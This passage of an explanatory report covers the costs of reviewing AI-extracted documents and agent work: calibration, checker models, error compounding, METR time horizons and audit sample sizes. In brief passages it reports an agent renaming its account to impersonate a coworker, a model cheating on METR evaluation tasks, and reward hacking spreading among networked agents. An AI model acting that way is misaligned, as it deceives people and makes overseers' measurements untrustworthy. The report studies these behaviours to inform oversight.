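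| Share of errors among the 500 flagged | Errors in the other 9,500 | Error rate in the other 9,500 | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | $0.20 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.11% | $0.40 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.21% | $0.60 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.42% | $1.00 |
| 52.5% | 95 | 1% | $2.10 |
| 5% (flags no better than chance) | 190 | 2% | $4.00 |

Each percentage point adds 4 cents a document. At 52.5 percent, selective review loses its advantage over full review, because the error rate in the unread documents reaches the review threshold of 1 percent. The advantage disappears sooner when errors cost more. If an escaped error costs $5,005, the threshold is 0.04 percent, and even the flags that find 95 percent of errors miss too many. Selective review would then cost $5.20 a document, more than twice as much as full review.

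These figures don't account for an advantage of selective review, which is that people miss fewer errors when errors are common, and 38 percent of the flagged documents are wrong. In the search experiment, people missed 10 percent of targets when half the displays held one. If reviewers missed the same share of errors in the flagged pile, selective review would cost 78 cents a document, compared with $3.34 for full review at the 31 percent miss rate for rare targets.

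### Ranking documents and setting a cut-off

Firms can use simple rules to flag documents for review, such as those with an unknown supplier, a total that doesn't match the sum of the lines, or an amount above a limit. They can also use a confidence score, which may be the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, a percentage it gives when asked, or the agreement among several answers to the same request. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance claims that combines a confidence cut-off of 0.7 with quality flags for each claim.

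*GLiDE* (2026) sets out the usual rule, which is to accept every answer that scores at or above a cut-off and send the rest to a person. In the example, the share of answers accepted (coverage) is 95 percent, and the error rate among them (selective risk) is 0.11 percent. A firm can change the cut-off at any time, whereas models learn to abstain during training.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. It discriminates if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 for a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

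A confidence score can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers at all. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports 30 percent confidence in every answer. If the 98 percent model reported 98 percent confidence in every document, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the firm would have to choose its 500 documents at random. Suppose instead that the model reported 60 percent confidence in every right document and 50 percent in every wrong one. It would be badly calibrated, but the firm could catch all 200 errors by checking only the 200 documents that scored below 55 percent.

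A calibrated confidence score lets the firm calculate the cut-off from its costs. The review threshold is a 1 percent chance of error, so a person should check every document with less than 99 percent confidence. The firm can also adjust the cut-off for each document, for instance to 99.98 percent for the $10,105 invoices described earlier. If the score is badly calibrated, one in twenty documents scored at 99 percent might be wrong, and the same rule would still let those documents through without review.

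Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. The firm checks a sample, sees how often answers with each score are right, and relabels the scores to match. Zellinger did this with about 300 examples per benchmark and found that, for most models and benchmarks, answers above a given confidence were then right at least that often. But 300 examples provide little evidence about calibration near 99 percent, where even a perfectly calibrated model would make only about three errors in 300.

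Recalibration changes confidence scores but not their order, so it can't make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence that models stated in words was off by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. Recalibration cut the gap to about 3 points or less, but AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right from wrong answers, stayed between 0.53 and 0.60. Grimbly found the same limit when testing seven open models on exam questions. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in African languages. To match its English error rate, a model could answer only 7.6 percent of the African-language questions, and recalibration did not raise that share.

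### How well the scores work on documents

The scores that are easiest to obtain are poor at separating correct from incorrect fields in documents. In *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), GPT-4o extracted data from invoices and got 27 percent of the fields wrong. On 267 test fields, AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence, 0.71 for the model's word probabilities and 0.74 for agreement among five answers. With a cut-off of 50 percent, almost every field passed on all three scores. Kumar attributes many of the errors to the document itself. If a scan is blurred, the software that converts it to text may produce nonsense, which the model then copies with high confidence.

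Kumar got much better results by adding evidence from the page. He had the model read the page twice, once to extract each field in turn and once to list whatever values it could find. A classifier combined the agreement between the two readings with the legibility of the text and the position of each value, and reached an AUROC of 0.928. The paper also reports 99.1 percent accuracy on the 80 percent of fields with the highest scores. That is impossible if only 73 percent of all fields were right, because even a perfect ranking would give only 92 percent accuracy on those fields.

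The next table estimates what such scores would be worth to the document firm. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong documents follow bell curves of equal width, and that the firm reviews every document with more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

| AUROC | Documents reviewed | Errors that escape | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9,630 | 3 | $2.09 |
| 0.74 | 6,300 | 22 | $1.80 |
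| 0.928 | 2,580 | 17 | $0.95 |
| 0.99 | 940 | 6 | $0.41 |

A score with an AUROC of 0.60 saves one cent per document compared with full review. Kumar's best score would cut the cost by more than half. However, a 98 percent accurate model makes fewer errors, and they may be harder to pick out than those of a model that gets a quarter of fields wrong. Matching the 40 cents in the example requires an AUROC of about 0.99.

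Choosing the cut-off from a sample can also let through more errors than intended. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, studied 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts, and only 49 percent of the fields were right. The aim was to accept as many fields as possible while keeping errors among them to 10 percent. The standard method picks the lowest cut-off that meets the target on a labelled sample. When Gurram used the same sample to build the score and choose the cut-off, 12.7 percent of accepted fields were wrong, and the method missed the target in 38 of 40 random splits of the data.

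Using separate samples brought the average error rate down to 9.6 percent, with 32 percent of fields accepted. The rate was still above 10 percent in nearly half the splits, partly because errors cluster. A receipt that is hard to read tends to produce several, so a thousand fields provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. To be 90 percent confident of meeting the target, a firm could accept only 14 percent of fields after correcting for clustering, and 6 percent under Gurram's strictest method.

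These results somewhat understate the model's accuracy. When three people rechecked 149 of the accepted fields, they found two errors, or 1.3 percent. The automatic marking had counted many right answers as wrong, which made the cut-offs stricter than they needed to be.

### When the less accurate model needs less review

A 99 percent accurate model with useless confidence scores costs the firm $2.05 a document, whether or not the firm reviews every document. The 98 percent model with good flags makes twice as many errors but costs 40 cents a document, because the firm can use the flags to find them.

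In Gurram's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 57 percent of its fields right and Sonnet 5 got 49 percent, but Haiku's stated confidence was worse at separating right fields from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.61 against 0.85). With the same method and 10 percent target, the firm could accept 17 percent of Haiku's fields and 33 percent of Sonnet's. The comparison is rough because the two models did not extract the same fields.

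In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) used the length of a model's reasoning as a sign of uncertainty on the 500 hard math questions from their earlier study. They sent the questions with the longest reasoning to a person, and assumed this person would answer instantly and correctly.

| Model | Errors with no deferral | Errors on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | 0.5 to 1% after deferring 7.5% |
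| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | About 3% after deferring 20% |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.8% | No improvement |

Qwen3 has a range because the paper gives different figures for it. R1 made 50% more errors than o3 overall, but fewer on the questions that were not deferred. The difference is only about three errors in 400 questions, which could be chance. It is clearer that deferral did not lower o3's error rate. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's tuning of the reasoning process weakened the link between reasoning length and question difficulty, and another signal might work better.

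They also note that questions that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. They suggest choosing experts only by their performance on difficult questions, because someone who does well on average may do badly on the questions sent for review. The same applies to invoices, since a smudged total is no easier for a clerk to read than for a model.

In a further test, the researchers had the faster Llama 3.1 405B take each question first and answer it, send it to a person, or pass it to the reasoning model. When 60 percent of questions bypassed the reasoning model, fees for the R1 system fell by 46 percent and waiting time by 37 percent, but average accuracy fell from 96 to 91 percent. At $205 an error, the additional errors would cost about $10 a question, while R1's entire fee was 8 cents a question.

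Weaker models with better confidence scores are probably the exception. Across 287 pairs of models and languages, Grimbly found that AUROC generally rose with accuracy. But the pattern may not hold for the particular models a firm is considering, so the firm should compare how many documents each would leave for review.

### A second model as the checker

A firm can also have a second model check every document and flag likely errors. Suppose the checker catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 20 percent of correct documents. It would flag 2,120 of the 10,000 documents, including 160 of the 200 with errors. More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, but the cost would still be well below that of full review, at $1.32 a document plus the checker's fee.

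Real checkers may catch less. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors. When another developer's model did one of the two reviews, the figure rose to 56.7 percent. That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from using a stronger checker rather than two different ones. A cheap checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the same-model review.

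Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't measure how often a checker shares the drafting model's mistakes. Shared mistakes can be expensive. Suppose two 98 percent accurate models each read all 10,000 documents, and a person checks the ones on which they differ. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 documents. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, two or three errors go undetected, and the cost is 23 cents a document before fees. If instead half of each model's errors fall on the same 100 documents, the same 60 percent rate leaves 60 errors undetected, and the cost rises to $1.35 a document.

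Song cites the 60 percent figure from an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more similar errors. Most of the questions were multiple choice, which makes matching wrong answers more likely than they would be on an invoice. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, shared errors limited the grading cascades and persisted even when the language models reasoned at length.

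*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found differences between checkers. It compared the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when judging whether work met its requirements. The overlap averaged 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. On coding, GPT-5.4 was too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. But a low overlap doesn't prove that errors are independent. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, models that each erred at random on 30 percent of items would overlap by 18 percent. At a 2 percent error rate, chance alone would produce an overlap of only 1 percent.

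According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), some of the false agreement between two models can be detected without knowing the right answer, because it shows up as contradictions in their answers. The rest can't be detected this way because both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a reviewer who sees only disagreements will miss those cases.

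### Flagging errors in food-assistance payments

The case for flags applies to SNAP, the large food-assistance programme in the United States. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of its cost if their payment errors reach 6 percent of benefits. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how states could use checks before payment to stay below that level. The simulation used caseworkers' errors from real audits, but the AI tool was hypothetical.

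The simulation compared two ways of directing reviewers. A statistical risk score ranks cases by their chance of an error without showing where the error might be. An AI flag points to a particular discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 percent of its flags would be right.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6 percent, 25 fell below it when reviewers used risk scores alone, and 19 did when they used AI flags alone. When reviewers used both, checking flagged cases first and then searching the others in order of risk, 26 fell below it. In jurisdictions where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

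Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time, so each correction takes about eight minutes. Searching one part of an unflagged case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so each correction takes at least 20 minutes, even if every part searched contains an error. When Chohlas-Wood varied the times and success rates, the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions where both methods worked.

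AI flags alone did worse because some errors leave no trace in the file. If an applicant never mentions a job, there is no pay stub to check. In Massachusetts, reviewers had no flags left to check while the state's error rate was still above 6 percent. The District of Columbia missed the target even with the combination, partly because reviewers checked only the flag in each case and left the other errors in place.

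### Checking documents that nobody flagged

The document firm has the same problem with confident errors, which no sensible cut-off will catch. Flagging more documents for review is an expensive way to find them. Reviewing another 500 documents costs $1,000 and has to catch at least five errors to cover that cost, but the 9,500 unflagged documents in the example contain only 10.

The model's own explanations may not help either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that larger models and further training raised accuracy but did not make wrong answers easier to recognise from the explanations, while adding relevant outside information did. Most of the raters were AI models, though a small study with people supported the result.

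The firm also can't tell from the flagged documents that only 10 errors remain, because reviewers would find 190 errors there whether the other documents contained 10 more or 100. To check, it could review a random sample of 500 unflagged documents. If 100 errors remained, the sample would contain about five on average, and it would contain none only about once in 200 tries. Reviewing the sample would add 10 cents to the cost per document, bringing the total to 50 cents.

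The sample also provides unbiased data for recalibrating the scores. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites 1983 work on medical tests showing that checking only the cases a screen selects gives biased results unless the analysis accounts for the selection.

Ham and colleagues also propose SCALE, a cheaper way to run such audits that tests whether the error rate of a whole batch is low or high. For each item, SCALE selects an AI judge, a person, or the judge and then a person, and it stops when the evidence is strong enough. In simulations, the task was to distinguish a 10 percent error rate from a 20 percent rate with a judge that was right 80 percent of the time. When a person cost ten times as much as the judge, SCALE cost 36 percent less than the cheaper of using only people or only the judge. Stricter limits on wrong conclusions raised the saving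 to 39 percent. SCALE saved about 20 percent when a person cost five or twenty times as much as the judge, and nothing at two or fifty times.

The same judge would be much less useful for distinguishing 98 percent accuracy from 99.9 percent. It would flag 21.2 percent of documents at 98 percent accuracy and 20.1 percent at 99.9 percent, because nearly all its flags would be false alarms. The firm would need a very large sample or a far better judge to detect the difference.

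Random checks have to continue after the first batch, because a new invoice layout can cause errors even in outputs with high confidence scores. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* recommends regularly auditing the model's output against experts' work and tracking how often the model fills in each field. With tracking, the firm can notice if the model suddenly leaves the date blank on a third of invoices, without reading any of them.

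## Small error rates in tasks with many steps

The 10,000 invoices are separate items, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. In other work, each step uses the result of the one before. Suppose the firm asks its model to settle a supplier's account in 20 steps, matching orders to deliveries and invoices and carrying a balance forward. A model that does such a job by itself, using other software, is called an agent. The whole account now counts as one item, and a mistake in any step makes it wrong.

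If q is the error rate per step, each step succeeds with probability 1 − q. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all n steps succeed with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

| Steps | 98% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 34 | 50% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |
| 693 | Almost 0% | 50% |

An agent that makes a twentieth as many errors per step can take about twenty times as many steps before its success rate falls to 50 percent.

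If checking an account costs as much as checking an invoice did, and a mistake costs as much too, the review threshold is still a 1 percent chance of error. The 99.9 percent model can then work unchecked on tasks of up to ten steps, while the 98 percent model needs review even for a single step. A model would need to get 99.995 percent of steps right to get 99.9 percent of 20-step accounts right.

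### Where to put the checks

The firm also has to decide when to check a long chain of steps. A reviewer who looks only at the finished account may find that step 3 was wrong and that all the work after it was wasted. Checking more often limits the wasted work but costs more.

Suppose an account takes 100 steps, each step costs $1 in fees and waiting, and a check costs $2 however many steps it covers. The reviewer catches every error, and the agent then redoes all the steps since the last check. Let d be the cost of a step, v the cost of a check, q the probability of an error in a step, and m the number of steps between checks. One attempt at m steps costs md + v and succeeds with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, so getting all m steps right costs (md + v)/(1 − q)ᵐ on average.

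| Steps between checks | Cost per account at 98% | Cost per account at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $769 | $113 |
| 50 | $286 | $109 |
| 25 | $179 | $111 |
| 10 | $147 | $121 |
| 5 | $155 | $141 |
| 1 | $306 | $300 |

With the 98 percent model, checking about every ten steps is cheapest for the firm. A single check at the end would cost five times as much. With the 99.9 percent model, two checks are cheapest, but a single check at the end costs only 3 percent more, so the firm may as well wait until the agent finishes to check its work.

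A simple formula gives roughly the same spacing. Checks cost v/m per step, and errors waste about qmd per step. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

m = √(v/(qd))

Because of the square root, a twentyfold cut in errors puts the checks only about 4.5 times as far apart. If a longer stretch takes longer to check, the firm saves less by waiting and should check more often.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to the source of each failure. The typical error entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and its visible effect came about two thirds of a run later. This favours a check soon after the agent has made its plan. The reviewer also has to correct the plan, because returning the agent to an earlier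 state would have been enough in only 35 of the runs. In 56, the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan or policy.

A check is also useful just before any step that nobody can undo. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

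### A half-life for agents

Few real tasks have a known number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the agent has a 50 percent chance of success, according to a curve fitted to its results. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

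The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already got. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. It is the chain formula with very small steps. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

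2^(−t/T)

The agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent that completes half of 10-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 20-hour tasks.

If T is the 50 percent horizon, the horizon for a higher success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 98 percent horizon is about 1/34 of T and the 99.9 percent horizon about 1/693, the same figures as in the chain. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would reach 98 percent only on tasks of about 17 minutes, and 99.9 percent on tasks of about 52 seconds.

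When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months. If horizons at every success rate grow at that pace, agents would reach 99.9 percent on tasks of a given length about two and a half years after they reach 98 percent. With the four-month doubling time given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the gap would be about a year and a half.

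The early data fitted the constant-hazard model fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best language model, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The constant-hazard model predicts 0.32, and the difference is within the margin of error.

### When most failures come early

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as the task goes on. With T as the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success is

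2^(−(t/T)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every model, which convinced Ord that the hazard falls. Ord puts κ at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for the leading models as 0.6 to 0.9.

A falling hazard raises the success rate on long tasks. With κ at 0.6, the ten-hour agent would complete 35 percent of 20-hour tasks instead of 25 percent. But both curves give the same success rate at ten hours, so an agent that fails less often in the later hours must fail more often in the first minutes, and therefore on short tasks.

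| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with κ = 0.9 | Horizon with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 98% | 17 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

With κ at 0.6, the agent would never be 99.9 percent reliable on useful work, because no firm delegates tasks as short as 0.7 seconds. The figures depend heavily on which curve is used. METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that its 99 percent horizon is twenty times as long. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

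The curve may also fall because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. After a few hours nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average hazard has dropped even though each task's hazard is unchanged. Zhao proves that a curve like Hamilton's can come from tasks whose hazard is constant or even rising.

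There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

The success rate for a short task chosen at random is the same under either explanation, but the best remedy differs. If agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, an early check is the most useful. If some kinds of task are harder than others, the firm should find out which kinds its agent always gets right and stop checking those.

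### Measured horizons at 80 percent and above

METR publishes time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes GPT-5's horizons in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours and a little over one hour. Given the same 50 percent horizons, a constant hazard would predict 80 percent horizons of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and nearly four hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The measured 80 percent horizons are much shorter, as would be expected if more failures came early.

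A few failures on very easy tasks account for much of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, while its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Another version of the analysis caps success at 99.5 percent, since people seem to fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. Under that cap, the estimated success rate stays below 99.9 percent however short the task is.

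METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's current tasks have also become too easy for the best models. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's horizon.

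*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. METR's staff scored evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful. The human times used to calculate horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in these times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed.

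Horizons appear far shorter on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's data, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's, so theirs are about 12 and 9 minutes. Even if the chance of failure per minute is constant, a model with a 12-minute horizon at 80 percent would reach 98 percent success only on tasks of about a minute.

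The OpenAI figures also suggest that short tasks fail more often than they would under a constant hazard. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If three hours is typical, a constant hazard would put the 80 percent horizon at about 50 minutes, four times Naam's figure. The comparison is rough, and some of the short tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

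### When multiplication overstates the need for review

An agent can repair a mistake before it does harm. If it repairs 80 percent of its errors, a 2 percent error rate per step becomes 0.4 percent, and success over 20 steps rises from 67 to 92 percent. To match the 99.9 percent model, it would have to repair 95 percent of its errors, the same share that a human reviewer had to catch.

Wang and colleagues found few successful repairs. In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error. These figures are bound to understate how often agents repair their mistakes, because a run with a repaired mistake would probably have succeeded and so would not be in the sample.

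People may recover from mistakes better than models do. In METR's data, people completed about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would halve every hour and a half, falling to about 0.4 percent at 12 hours. Forethought mistakenly gives this prediction as 6.25 percent, so it understates how far people exceed it. One possible reason is that people correct earlier mistakes, though a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce a similar curve.

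Automatic tests can do some of the repair work. If a test costs 2 cents instead of the reviewer's $2 and catches every error, then by the spacing formula it should run after every step of the 98 percent model's work. A test that catches only some errors still lowers the error rate used in the chain formula. A second model used as the tester may make some of the same errors as the agent and so catch fewer than expected.

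Errors also cluster, which leaves more tasks free of errors. At 98 percent accuracy per step, an agent that processes 10,000 accounts of 20 steps each makes 4,000 errors. If these are independent, about 3,320 accounts contain at least one. If they all fall in the hardest tenth of the accounts, where the agent gets a fifth of the steps wrong, only about 990 accounts do. The firm could then review only that tenth, if it can recognise the hard accounts in advance.

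Results cluster strongly in METR's data. Zhao cites an analysis in which a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result for 83 percent of the pairs of model and task. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent.

Longer tasks are not always harder. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, although a constant risk of failure per minute would make the longer tasks about fifteen times as risky. The kind of work can matter more than its length. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

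Finally, many steps have no effect on the result. An agent may open the wrong file, close it and carry on. If only 5 of the 20 steps can change the account's balance, the 98 percent model gets 90 percent of accounts right.

### When it understates the need

The chain formula assumes that a step is as easy in a long task as in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a separate 24-step task. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such pairs, trying each task eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when 24 more steps followed. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the difference was twice as large.

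Much of the loss of accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although on Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens. The tests used two small models and an artificial task, so the effect may be larger or smaller in office work. But a firm that measures q on short jobs and multiplies to estimate accuracy on long ones could easily be too optimistic.

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct middle value, and its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. A human check in the middle may therefore reduce later errors as well as limit wasted work, because it lets the agent start a new task from a verified result.

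*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise finds that the hazard rises during a run and advises firms to plan for less success than multiplication predicts. But its own projections show more success than multiplication predicts. It gives an average reliability of 61 percent per step and 42 percent success over eight steps, while multiplying 61 percent across eight steps gives only 2 percent. Averaging over models or tasks with very different reliabilities could explain the gap.

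Success rates can also fall sharply when a familiar task gets longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) extended a set of tasks for agents acting in a physical or simulated space. GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 percent on the shortest version to 7 percent on the longest, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96 to 4 percent. Both models are now old, and results varied widely between runs.

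An error rate measured step by step would miss failures that come from outside the model's steps. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of 58 failed runs of one system ended when a content filter stopped the agent and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

An agent can also pass the tests without doing the work. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a 50 percent horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, as it would for a firm that relied on the tests alone. METR considers neither figure robust.

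## How to show that a system is 99.9 percent accurate

A firm can stop reviewing every document once its model's error rate is below the review threshold. The firm has to estimate that rate from documents that somebody has checked, and the rarer the errors, the more checked documents it needs.

### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor checks n documents drawn at random and finds no errors. If the error rate is q and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is

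(1 − q)ⁿ

At an error rate of 2 percent, a sample of 149 documents is clean slightly less than 5 percent of the time. A firm that finds no errors in 149 documents can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is under 2 percent. In general, the upper limit after n clean documents is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. Showing that the error rate is under 0.1 percent takes a sample of 2,995 documents with no errors, about twenty times as many as showing that it is under 2 percent.

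If the auditor finds one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim requires a sample more than 50 percent larger. The table gives the sample sizes and their cost at $2 a document.

| Errors found | For "under 2%" | For "under 1%" | For "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 ($298) | 299 ($598) | 2,995 ($5,990) |
| 1 | 236 ($472) | 473 ($946) | 4,742 ($9,484) |
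| 2 | 313 ($626) | 628 ($1,256) | 6,294 ($12,588) |

The firm has to choose a row before the audit starts. If it plans for no errors, finds one and then extends the sample to 4,742, it gives a bad model a second chance to pass, and the firm's confidence in the result is lower than 95 percent.

A model that is exactly 99.9 percent accurate would fail the audit of 2,995 documents 95 percent of the time, because it would average about three errors in a sample of that size. A model would have to be about 99.99 percent accurate to pass three times in four.

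Few firms need to prove 99.9 percent accuracy. When an escaped error costs $205, a firm can drop review if the error rate is below 1 percent, and 299 documents without an error are enough to show that. A 99.9 percent accurate model passes this audit 74 percent of the time, and a 98 percent accurate model passes about once in 400 tries. Dropping review saves $1.80 a document, so the $598 audit pays for itself within about 330 documents. A firm that already reviews everything can use 299 of those reviews as its sample without paying anything extra.

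Proving accuracy costs much more when errors are expensive. If an escaped error costs $5,005, the threshold is 0.04 percent, and the firm must review 7,488 documents without finding an error. That review costs about $15,000, three quarters of the price of reviewing all 10,000.

### What a clean sample can hide

These sample sizes assume that the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only a share s of them, the sample has to be 1/s times as large. At the 69 percent detection rate from the rapid search experiment, showing that the error rate is under 0.1 percent takes about 4,340 documents in which the auditor finds no errors. At the 27 percent rate from the baggage game, it takes about 11,100, which is more than the whole batch. Auditors should therefore work more slowly than ordinary reviewers, and planting errors is a way to measure how many they miss.

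The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Lijo applies the rule to the 140 error-free briefs from the experiment with AI reviewers and gets an upper limit of 2.1 percent for the drafting model's error rate. A full check broke even at 4.5 percent, so the firm in the experiment could have skipped review. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and Lijo calls it generous to count them as 140 independent audits. If each set counted only once, the upper limit would be 14 percent, and review would have to continue.

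Errors can also spread when AI agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could cheat to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A firm that audits agents one at a time could therefore find little cheating, but much more once the agents share their work.

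### When the answer key is wrong

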